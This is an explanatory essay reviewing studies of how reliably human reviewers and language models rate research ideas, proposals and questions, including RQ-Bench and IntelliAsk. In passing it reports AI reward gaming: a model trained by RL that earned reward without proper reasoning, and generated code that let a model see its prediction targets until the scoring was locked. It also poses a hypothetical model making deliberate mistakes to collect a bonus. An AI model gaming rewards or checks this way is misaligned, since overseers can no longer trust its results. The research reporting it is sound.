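A review that finds no fault is much weaker evidence than one that identifies a fault. Area chairs described cases in which one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. The equivalent faults in a research question are a false presupposition or an answer that already exists. If one reviewer finds either, that is usually enough to reject the question, however many others liked it.

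Review scores can also distinguish the best work from the worst on average, as the NIH grants in the top 2 percentiles suggest. They are much worse at ranking good work, and worst at judging the qualities that matter most for a research question. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, all of which NIH eventually funded in some form. The average of three reviewers' overall impact scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

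Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count a scientist's grants and publications. For significance, a reliability of 0.5 would require at least 17 reviewers, which implies a reliability of about 0.15 for the usual three. Even a perfect measure of significance would correlate with the three reviewers' average at only √0.15, or 0.39. Reliability would be higher for a more varied set of proposals, but in a test of research questions that relied on three reviewers per question, a good judge could easily score poorly.

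## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Studies of grant review can't show what the rejected applicants would have achieved. In two linked studies, researchers at Stanford University avoided this problem by recruiting people to carry out ideas whether or not reviewers had liked them. The ideas came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text.

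### Ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 NLP researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model far weaker than current ones, generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. The study compared the researchers' ideas with 49 that the model ranked highest and 49 that Si picked from the model's output. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than guessing when they tried to identify the model's ideas.

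A group of 79 researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, novelty averaged 4.84 for human ideas, 5.64 for the model's top-ranked ideas and 5.81 for those Si picked. Human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility (6.61, against 6.34 and 6.44), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were also fairly ordinary. Most of the writers came up with theirs for the study, within ten days, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

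The novelty scores for the model's ideas may be too high, because reviewers normally assume that nobody has copied an idea on purpose. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts instead presumed plagiarism and searched for the sources of 50 model-written research documents, including four proposals from the Stanford study. They judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

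Reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with those picks 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024.

The spread of the overall scores also gives no sign that reviewers could tell the better human ideas from the worse ones. Individual scores for these ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90. If all 49 ideas had been equally good and the 119 scores had differed only by chance, the ideas' average scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.90/√(119/49), or 1.22. The actual figure was 1.16. For the model's top-ranked ideas, the actual figure was 1.34, compared with 1.14 expected by chance, so reviewers agreed somewhat about those.

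### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they knew. Nineteen received a person's idea and 24 received one of the model's. They each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

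| Average score (1–10) | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than people's ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell more than those of people's ideas, by a statistically significant amount on every measure. The gap in final scores was not statistically significant when each idea was counted as one data point.

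Reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers rated them on the assumption that they would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "[a]ssuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but added that the method might well fail. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures of success, which hardly anyone had mentioned when reading the plans.

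Ideas' overall scores before the work were also only weakly correlated with their overall scores afterwards. The correlation was 0.16 for people's ideas (95% confidence interval about −0.32 to 0.57) and −0.09 for the model's (about −0.48 to 0.32). These samples are too small to show that early ratings don't predict later ones, and noise in both sets of ratings would have made any real relationship look weaker.

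These results are stronger evidence against using ratings to choose methods than against using them to choose questions. A prompting method that fails may still have addressed a good question, and judging whether an idea would matter if it worked is similar to judging whether answering a question would change understanding. But low agreement among reviewers is a problem for both uses, and novelty ratings of questions alone, like those Sinhahajari and colleagues collected, are not followed by an experiment that could correct them.

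### Other explanations for the fall

Chance in the selection of ideas probably exaggerated the fall. Across the whole first study, the model's ideas led people's by at most 0.47 points on expected effectiveness, but among the 43 ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17 points. After those ideas were carried out, the model's scored 0.66 points below people's, a relative loss of 1.83 points. If the 43 ideas had been typical of the first study, the loss would have been closer to 1.1 points. The lead in novelty was about the same in both samples.

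The people carrying out the ideas also changed them, making an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each of the model's. Si and colleagues allowed changes to the experiments but not to the core method. One of the model's plans relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. In six others, researchers replaced a survey of human judges with automatic scoring because hiring the judges would have cost too much. One of those surveys was a main reason its idea had scored high on excitement. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions, and an unaffordable plan is arguably a fault in the idea.

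Unequal effort is another possible explanation, since people spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on the model's. However, reviewers rated the two sets of projects almost identically for code quality and for how faithfully the paper followed the plan.

The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, with the usual disagreement among them. But reviewers used the same form for both groups, so a harsher standard for finished papers can't by itself explain why one group's scores fell much further.

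The way the model's ideas were selected may explain more of the fall in their ratings. Each set of 49 came from about 1,400 distinct ideas across seven topics, so a judge who had only read the text kept roughly one idea in 29. Such strict selection on the text alone tends to favour ideas that look better than they are, as Goodhart's law would predict. Nobody filtered the human ideas in this way. A developer who generates thousands of ideas and keeps the most impressive should expect a similar fall.

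*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 71% of the quality gap between AI-generated and human economics papers to the ideas and 29% to the execution. Those shares match the relative sizes of the gaps in idea quality (2.23 standard deviations) and execution quality (0.90). They don't show how much a paper would improve if only its idea were better.

### Predicting which idea will work

If reviewers assume that an idea will work when they rate it, a separate forecast of its chances could supplement their ratings. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two methods compared in a conference paper had won on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. The model was given a summary of each method without its results, and a tool for searching earlier papers. After fine-tuning on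 6,000 pairs, it was right 77% of the time on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues treat as guessing. But they asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have some skill but lose points by favouring one position.

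The comparison with experts used 45 difficult pairs. Five NLP researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), but with so few pairs its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 77%. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, not much above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

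A model can get such questions right for bad reasons, for example by picking whichever idea is newer. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer, and that adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions. The researchers also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser. The system evidently uses some of these features, such as complexity, but they can't account for most of its success.

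A harder test used 33 comparisons from the unpublished Stanford projects. Accuracy fell to 63.6% (21 of 33), and the confidence interval includes 50%. Published methods may be easier to judge because their inventors have already dropped the versions that failed.

Later work suggests that the skill doesn't require a large model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small open model on pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to earn the reward without reasoning properly, so they had to train it on written examples of good reasoning first.

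Current models can also predict some results without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and ran them all. Five models then predicted the new scores from the code and the old score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. The actual results explained 49% of the variation in its predictions. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked highest would on average bring 70% (√0.49) of the gain from the best idea available.

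Models in this test did not favour their own ideas, but they all underestimated large changes. The choice of model to write the code also mattered little, since 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result when two different models implemented them. But the 82% is probably higher than it would be in practice. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would vary, and a change meant to do harm may be easy to spot. A research team usually chooses among ideas that are all meant to help.

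Records of past experiments help too. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments in nine settings. Giving models the findings from earlier experiments in the same setting increased the correlation between their rankings and the actual ones by 0.27. When models could choose only a fixed number of experiments to run, these findings raised the best improvement they found by 15.8%.

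### Judging whether a plan is sound

An experiment can produce a high score and still fail to test its hypothesis. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect this flaw before any results exist. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and kept 1,099 on which confident reviewers had agreed. A language model reconstructed each paper's original proposal, leaving out the results. Proposals count as sound if reviewers gave the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and as unsound if the average was 2 or lower.

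Under ordinary instructions, twelve models approved on average 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones. Averaging the accuracy on sound and unsound proposals gives about 59% under the ordinary instructions and 58% under the strict ones, so the strict instructions made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

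A rule that approved every proposal above a certain length would average 61%, slightly better than the typical model, although the rule has a small advantage because the researchers set the cut-off using the same proposals. GPT-5.4 scored about 70%. It approved 77% of sound proposals, but only 1% after the researchers swapped in datasets and measures from an unrelated field, so it can detect gross errors. In some of its mistakes, it identified a real weakness but still approved the plan.

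A basic problem with the label is that ICLR reviewers had read the whole paper and may have given a sensible plan a low score because it was carried out badly. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals, one researcher per proposal, without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound, so the models' leniency doesn't depend on which label is used.

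The published percentages imply that the researchers rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that ICLR reviewers had rated as sound, but accepted only 17 of the 208 that reviewers had rated as unsound. The finished papers may have supplied details or results that resolved doubts about the plan. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of the 50 rejections may also be mistakes.

SoundnessBench can therefore show that a model approves too many plans, but not how accurate a perfect judge of plans would be. It also leaves out disputed cases, where advice would be most useful. A rigorous test of a trivial question would count as sound. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are weaker than those Bansal and colleagues tested.

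### Training a model on the results of its own ideas

Testing an idea removes the need to predict how well it will work, and in some areas of AI research a computer can run the whole test. This takes hours, whereas citations take years to accumulate. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the code and reports a score. They gave it the problems of improving how a small model learns mathematics and training a small language model faster. Because the researchers fixed both goals in advance, a model can learn from the score which methods work, but not which questions are worth asking.

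They first used the scores to guide a search. In each round, a model was given earlier ideas with their results, then combined the successful ones or tried something different. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The winning solution simplified a standard algorithm and tuned its settings carefully. On the other problem, training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. During development, some ideas had gained an unfair advantage by letting the model see the text it was supposed to predict, so the researchers locked the scoring code.

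They then tried reinforcement learning, using each idea's score as the reward for the model that proposed it. The average score rose on both problems, but the best score in each round did not clearly improve. On the training-speed problem, 51 of the first 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the end of training 119 of 128 were. The model also wrote shorter reasoning, apparently because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and more often failed to run.

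Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it maximises the average score. Suppose a safe idea runs 95% of the time and scores 0.50, an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and scores 0.60, and ideas that fail to run score zero. The safe idea earns 0.475 on average and the ambitious one 0.24, so training favours the safe one. Yet a researcher who tried ten such ambitious ideas would have a 99% chance of getting at least one to run, and would then have a result that scores 0.60 instead of 0.50.

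Si and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, but stopped after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds. They suggest adding novelty and interestingness to the reward, if someone can find a way to compute them. The reward would then depend on the kind of judgement that reviewers in the first Stanford study barely agreed on.

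## RQ-Bench: research questions written by models, judged by models and by experts

A language model is the obvious candidate for computing a novelty reward because it can score thousands of ideas cheaply. Sinhahajari and colleagues tested language models as judges of research questions alone. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, released in June 2026, compares questions written by models with questions that researchers pursued.

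### Reconstructing the authors' questions

Papers don't always state their research question, so the team had language models reconstruct it. They started with about 200,000 computer science papers posted between January 2025 and April 2026, kept the most cited tenth in each subfield, and dropped any that hadn't appeared at a conference or in a journal. For each remaining paper, one model picked out the influential citations, meaning earlier works that inspired the paper or competed with it. Other models summarised the paper's contributions, listed the gaps in those earlier works that the paper addressed, and turned the gaps into questions. This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. Human checkers reviewed 50 of the questions and agreed that the papers addressed all of them.

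Six models then read the earlier works, but not the later paper, and each wrote five questions that would close a gap in them. These seldom matched the later paper's question. On a scale where 1 means the same topic but a different question and 3 means a paraphrase, the closest match among the five averaged 1.33 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and less for every other model. The same background can support many good questions, so a low score isn't a failure in itself.

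### Scores alone and side by side

Two of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also served as judges. They compared each question with the earlier works and scored it from 0 to 3 on three qualities:

- Originality runs from a paraphrase of something in the earlier works (0) to a framing that appears nowhere in them (3).
- Gap addressing runs from restating established content (0) to targeting a central gap (3).
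- Non-obviousness runs from the next experiment any reader would propose (0) to a striking angle that the earlier works don't hint at (3).

In standalone scoring, a judge rated one question at a time. In side-by-side scoring, it rated the authors' question together with all five from one model. Either way, the model won if the best of its five questions scored higher than the authors' question. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which did best. The last two rows count only the cases where it won with both judges.

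| | Non-obviousness | Originality | Gap addressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' question, average standalone score | 1.55 | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.5's best question, average standalone score | 2.08 | 2.79 | 2.98 |
| GPT-5.5 wins, standalone | 27.2% | 38.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 wins, side by side | 49.1% | 46.0% | 63.4% |

Scoring each question on its own produced many ties, partly because model judges rarely use the ends of a scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that people had scored for novelty from 1 to 5, and the models mostly answered 3 or 4. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models almost never call an idea "not novel". When the RQ-Bench judges saw the questions together, they picked a winner, usually GPT-5.5.

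### The experts' verdicts

In each of the 50 pairs, the two experts compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best question without being told which was which. One expert preferred the authors' question for non-obviousness in 78% of pairs and the other in 56%, while Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time and DeepSeek 52%.

One case started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The authors' question was how to build AlphaZero's kind of search into the training of reasoning language models. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play well under a particular shogi rule. Both experts chose the authors' question, and both models chose GPT-5.5's.

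The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but with the models in only 22% to 40%. Judges who lean in opposite directions will seldom agree, even if their verdicts on individual cases are unrelated, so the low figures don't show that the models reversed the experts' verdicts case by case. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this.

| | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
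|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |

The models' verdicts were therefore nearly unrelated to the experts' and barely related to each other's. Only Expert 1 clearly preferred the authors' questions, choosing them 39 times and GPT-5.5's 7 times. Expert 2 chose the authors' questions 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, a difference that could be luck.

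### Five chances against one

GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat the authors' single question. If a judge scored all six questions 1, 2 or 3 at random, the best of the five would beat the authors' question 62% of the time, tie 33% and lose 5%. Across the whole benchmark, DeepSeek's side-by-side scores for non-obviousness gave GPT-5.5 53% wins, 39% ties and 8% losses, which is no better than random scoring. Gemini gave it 79% wins, but a random judge who never awarded ties would have given it 83%.

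The experts' comparison was different because they saw only one of the five questions. For one background paper, Sinhahajari and colleagues print all five with a model judge's scores, and the experts saw the highest-scoring one. This selection inflates the models' preference for GPT-5.5's questions without inflating the experts' preference for the authors' questions. The results are therefore good evidence that the models missed something the experts saw, but much weaker evidence that models prefer model-written questions. Gemini's verdicts on the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, are even evidence against such a preference. The best of Qwen's five questions won and lost about equally often, so Gemini must have scored a typical Qwen question below the authors' more often than above it.

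The judges also can't have been favouring their own work, since neither wrote GPT-5.5's questions. They could still have favoured a model that behaves like them, a tendency found in research cited by *Who Judges Matters* (2026). But apparent favouritism often comes from judges being unsure of the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies of models preferring their own output, and attributes 89.6% of the measured effect, on average, to this uncertainty.

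### Narrow questions

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, amounting to small changes to a background paper. An invented pair shows the difference. Suppose a paper introduces a bonus that rewards a model for admitting its mistakes, and tests it on mathematics problems in English. Two people read it and ask:

- Does the bonus work equally well on tax questions in Portuguese?
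- Will a model that is rewarded for admitting mistakes start making mistakes so that it can admit them?

The tax question keeps the paper's method and changes only the setting, an idea that would occur to almost any reader. The question about deliberate mistakes applies to every reward of this kind, and if the answer were yes, it would undermine the whole approach.

Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to detect narrowness by measuring how similar each question was to the background papers. They used two programs that turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The authors' questions were more similar to the background than any model's. The invented pair suggests why, since "Portuguese" and "tax" appear nowhere in the paper, while the question about deliberate mistakes reuses its main terms. The programs measure shared subject matter, but a question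 is narrow when it can't be separated from a particular paper's method or results.

They then had the two model judges score this directly, as source-boundedness. A question scores 0 if it is about a broader problem and 3 if it tests, tunes or modifies the background paper's own contribution. The tax question would probably score 3, and the question about deliberate mistakes 0 or 1. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five averaged 1.17. When prompted to score source-boundedness, both judges usually detected the difference. In the 50 cases the experts had judged, Gemini rated the authors' question as less source-bound 82% of the time and DeepSeek 90%.

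Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that the experts' judgements of non-obviousness correlate strongly with narrowness. Their data don't support this for individual questions. Choosing the less source-bound question matched expert 1's verdict in 72% to 76% of cases and expert 2's in 46% to 50%. Always choosing the authors' question would have done better, matching 78% and 56%. Source-boundedness differs on average between the authors' questions and GPT-5.5's, but it hasn't been shown to predict which of two questions an expert will find less obvious.

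The instructions also encouraged narrowness by forbidding themes from outside the supplied text. GPT-5.5 could hardly have connected AlphaZero with language models under that rule. When the researchers removed it and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its questions' source-boundedness fell from 1.00 to 0.47, level with the authors' questions. Gemini's own scores for their non-obviousness also fell, from 1.81 to 1.46. Sinhahajari and colleagues infer that model judges confuse narrowness with novelty. But the new instructions also dropped the requirement that questions be specific and answerable, so the questions may have become vaguer.

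In 50 new cases, the experts agreed that the models' questions were broader but still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of cases. Narrowness therefore can't be the only thing the experts disliked about the models' questions.

### Questions written with hindsight

The human-written questions had advantages over an ordinary researcher's because they came from published papers that were among the most cited in their subfields. In the first Stanford study, by contrast, experts rated models' ideas as more novel than people's, perhaps because most of those people had come up with their ideas for the study within ten days.

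A more serious problem is that the model that reconstructed each question had access to the paper's answer. One reconstructed question was how a controlled bias, introduced through a reward model that scores each reasoning step, could improve the accuracy of a technique for speeding up language models. This question already contains most of the solution. The experts may therefore have been comparing a paper's central idea with GPT-5.5's question, and an idea that worked can easily seem less obvious than a question nobody has tried to answer.

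The experts may also have guessed which questions a model wrote. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers assessed model-written proposals and real papers without being told which were which. They labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. A single question gives fewer clues than a proposal, but GPT-5.5's questions have noticeable patterns, such as listing several performance measures in a row. A fairer test would use questions that researchers wrote down before they started work, including ones they later abandoned.

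### Do other studies find the same?

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) avoided the best-of-five problem by pairing each human idea with a single model-written one. The human ideas came from top-rated submissions to ICLR 2026 whose originality reviewers had praised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the other ideas in one attempt, without access to the literature, and the researchers assumed these were less novel. A computer science professor who didn't know the sources checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

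The six model judges were generally less accurate on these pairs than on pairs of strong and weak human ideas. They were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When the researchers removed the mention of reviewers, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points to below 50%. Letting judges search for related work helped only some of them. RQ-Bench used one set of instructions for each type of scoring, so its percentages might have been quite different with another reasonable wording.

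Model judges do better when models wrote everything they are comparing. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 model-written proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Averaging reduces noise, so a third, equally good expert would be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.63, slightly better than the model judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge matched individual experts' choices between model-written reports 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 58% of the time. That comparison used only ten pairs of reports.

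*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, is less encouraging. In it, 105 computer science researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons of model-written proposals. The best of 14 model judges matched the researchers' overall preferences 72.6% of the time, and most scored below 70%. The researchers agreed with each other on novelty in only 54.4% of comparisons, so the low agreement between the RQ-Bench experts is not unusual.

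*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) conflicts with RQ-Bench more directly. In its comparisons between a model's idea and a reference idea, GPT-5.1 agreed with two human annotators on originality about 72% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance if the annotators and GPT-5.1 both usually favoured the same side. Still, the result shows that model judges don't always contradict people in such comparisons.

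### The kinds of ideas models propose

A judge who reads one question at a time can't notice that a model keeps asking the same kind of question. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looked for such patterns using 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. As in RQ-Bench, a model identified each paper's main idea and the earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then each proposed one idea based on the titles and abstracts of those works. Another model sorted every idea by the kind of gap that motivated it and the kind of method it used.

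The nine models' ideas were much more likely than human ideas to combine existing work. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the observation that two bodies of work were disconnected, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5.1% of human ideas. People more often changed one specific thing. "Replace" was the main verb in one-sentence summaries of 9.1% of human ideas, compared with 0.9% of those from the two models examined in detail.

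Extended reasoning raised the share of ideas about disconnected work from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the models summaries of the full papers didn't help either, and more neutral instructions reduced the share slightly for one model and increased it for the other. But every version of the task gave the model several papers and asked for one coherent idea, which encourages combining them in a way that starting from a failed experiment, as a researcher might, does not.

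This narrowness differs from the kind the RQ-Bench experts described. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that models propose too few kinds of idea, while individual human ideas were often more local. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for identifying a precise obstacle and avoiding generic wording, but at least 47% of them still started from disconnected work.

Resemblance to human research is a poor measure of quality, so training a model to produce the same mix of ideas as people do wouldn't necessarily make its ideas better. Zhong and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using literature up to the end of 2025, and compared them with papers published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched one another's. Proposals with no human counterpart got lower ratings for their chances of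 success than proposals with one, so they don't seem to have been promising directions that people had overlooked. But the reviewers gave the lowest ratings to Llama 4 Scout, the model whose proposals matched the most human ideas.

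## IntelliAsk: a model trained to ask reviewers' questions

The general-purpose models that judged RQ-Bench gave verdicts almost unrelated to the experts'. A developer can instead train a judge on experts' ratings and use its scores as a reward. In *Preference Optimization for Review Question Generation Improves Writing Quality*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) used this method to train IntelliAsk, a model that generates the kind of questions reviewers ask about papers.

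### Collecting and rating questions

The team downloaded the public reviews of ICLR 2024 and used Gemini 2.0 to extract about 151,000 questions word for word. Filters removed the vague and speculative questions already mentioned, as well as questions under 100 characters, near-duplicates and remarks about typos, leaving about 15,500 questions on 5,841 papers. The team's instructions give "Would the method fail if using a non-contrastive pre-trained model?" as an example of a question to reject, although the answer could show how far a result depends on one design choice.

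Four annotators, all authors of the study, then rated 572 questions about papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Reviewers had written some of the questions and language models the rest, and the annotators didn't know which were which. They began with a scale from 1 to 5, but more than 85% of their ratings were either 1 or 5, so they switched to three yes-or-no criteria:

- Effort: answering the question takes real thought, such as connecting different sections of the paper.
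- Evidence: the question points to a particular result, assumption or argument and probes it.
- Grounding: the question refers to the paper's actual methods, experiments or claims, and wouldn't fit almost any other paper.

A question's total score runs from 0 to 3. In the invented paper about a bonus for admitting mistakes, one reviewer asked whether the bonus would lead a model to make mistakes deliberately. Another reviewer might point out that section 3 gives the bonus as 0.20 points but the totals in the appendix only add up if it was 0.25, and ask which value the authors used and whether the comparison in section 5 still holds.

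The question about the totals meets all three criteria. The question about deliberate mistakes takes effort to answer, but it cites no result, so it fails on evidence. It could also fail on grounding, because it applies to any reward of this kind. It would score 1 or 2, and the filter might have removed it as speculative. It is still the more important question, because the discrepancy in the totals may only be a misprint.

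### The reward model

The reward model, IntelliReward, is built on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reads the paper and the question. The team left its weights unchanged and added three small networks, which learn to predict the annotators' three answers from the model's internal activations. Training them took less than 30 minutes on one GPU. On ratings held back from training, IntelliReward was right 72% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 was right 53% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 37% and GPT-4.1 32%. Fine-tuning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53%.

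Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so GPT-4.1's score of 32% suggests a consistent bias. If the ratings came equally from reviewers and the three models, their average scores imply that only about a quarter of the answers were yes. A judge that always said yes would then be right about 25% of the time, so GPT-4.1 probably approved most questions, much as models approved most of the unsound plans in SoundnessBench.

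A judge that always output "no" would be right about 75% of the time, which is better than IntelliReward. But it would be useless as a reward because every question would get the same score. IntelliReward was right more than 70% of the time on both the yes answers and the no answers, so it can distinguish them. However, because few questions deserve a pass, many of its passes are mistakes. If it is right 72% of the time on each kind of answer, it correctly passes 0.25 × 0.72 = 18% of questions on a given criterion and wrongly passes 0.75 × 0.28 = 21%. More than half of its passes would then be wrong, and a model trained on them would often be rewarded for questions that don't meet the criterion.

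### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Sharma and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reviewers' questions. The model learned the questions' tone but not their depth, and its average score from IntelliReward rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 out of 3. OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer, which other teams had fine-tuned on reviews, each scored 0.10. For a paper on a new version of DQN, a method by which programs learn to play games, OpenReviewer asked why the authors hadn't compared it with other versions, a question that would suit almost any paper on the subject.

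Fine-tuning probably failed because it trains a model to predict every word of a reviewer's question, and most of those words are ordinary phrasing. The few words that contain the reviewer's insight are hard to predict from the paper, so a small model can improve its predictions considerably without learning to produce those words.

Reinforcement learning with IntelliReward's scores as the reward raised the small model's average to 0.17. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.28 to 0.55 and became IntelliAsk-32B. The small model may have gained less because it had so little to learn from. Its average started at 0.02, so at most about 2% of its questions can have scored above zero. It wrote eight questions per paper, so for roughly five papers in six, all eight would have scored zero, and there would have been no higher-scoring question to reinforce.

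IntelliAsk-32B's question about the DQN paper was whether learning more steps at once would keep reducing the theoretical error, since other terms in the formula might grow too. The human reviewer had asked for a more precise figure for the extra computing time. The model's question seems more insightful here, although the IntelliAsk team chose the example.

The comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is biased towards reinforcement learning, because the team used IntelliReward both as the reward in training and to grade the results. The annotators didn't rate the fine-tuned model's questions, and the team fine-tuned only the small model.

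*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison using clarifying questions. The researchers removed the recommended procedure and the required format from professional writing tasks. A model could ask a simulated user up to five questions, and GPT-4o then wrote the document. In reinforcement learning, a question earned a reward if its answer drew on the hidden information. The final test didn't reuse that reward but checked the document against a list of requirements.

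| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on invented conversations | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Preference training on questions from real meetings | – | 0.57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.65 | – |

Imitation made both models slightly worse. But the conversations they imitated came from a language model that could see the hidden information, so its questions may have depended on knowing the answers. GPT-4o improved when it learned from questions people had asked in meetings. So the quality of the examples seems to matter as well as the method. The reward in this study also depended on someone already having the missing information, which is not true of a research question.

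### The human evaluation

The annotators also rated questions about more than 100 papers without knowing who or what had written each question. The last column shows the share of a question's main words that appear on the paper's first page, which the team used as a sign of shallow reading.

| Source | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total (0–3) | First-page words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 | 28% |
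| o3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 17% |
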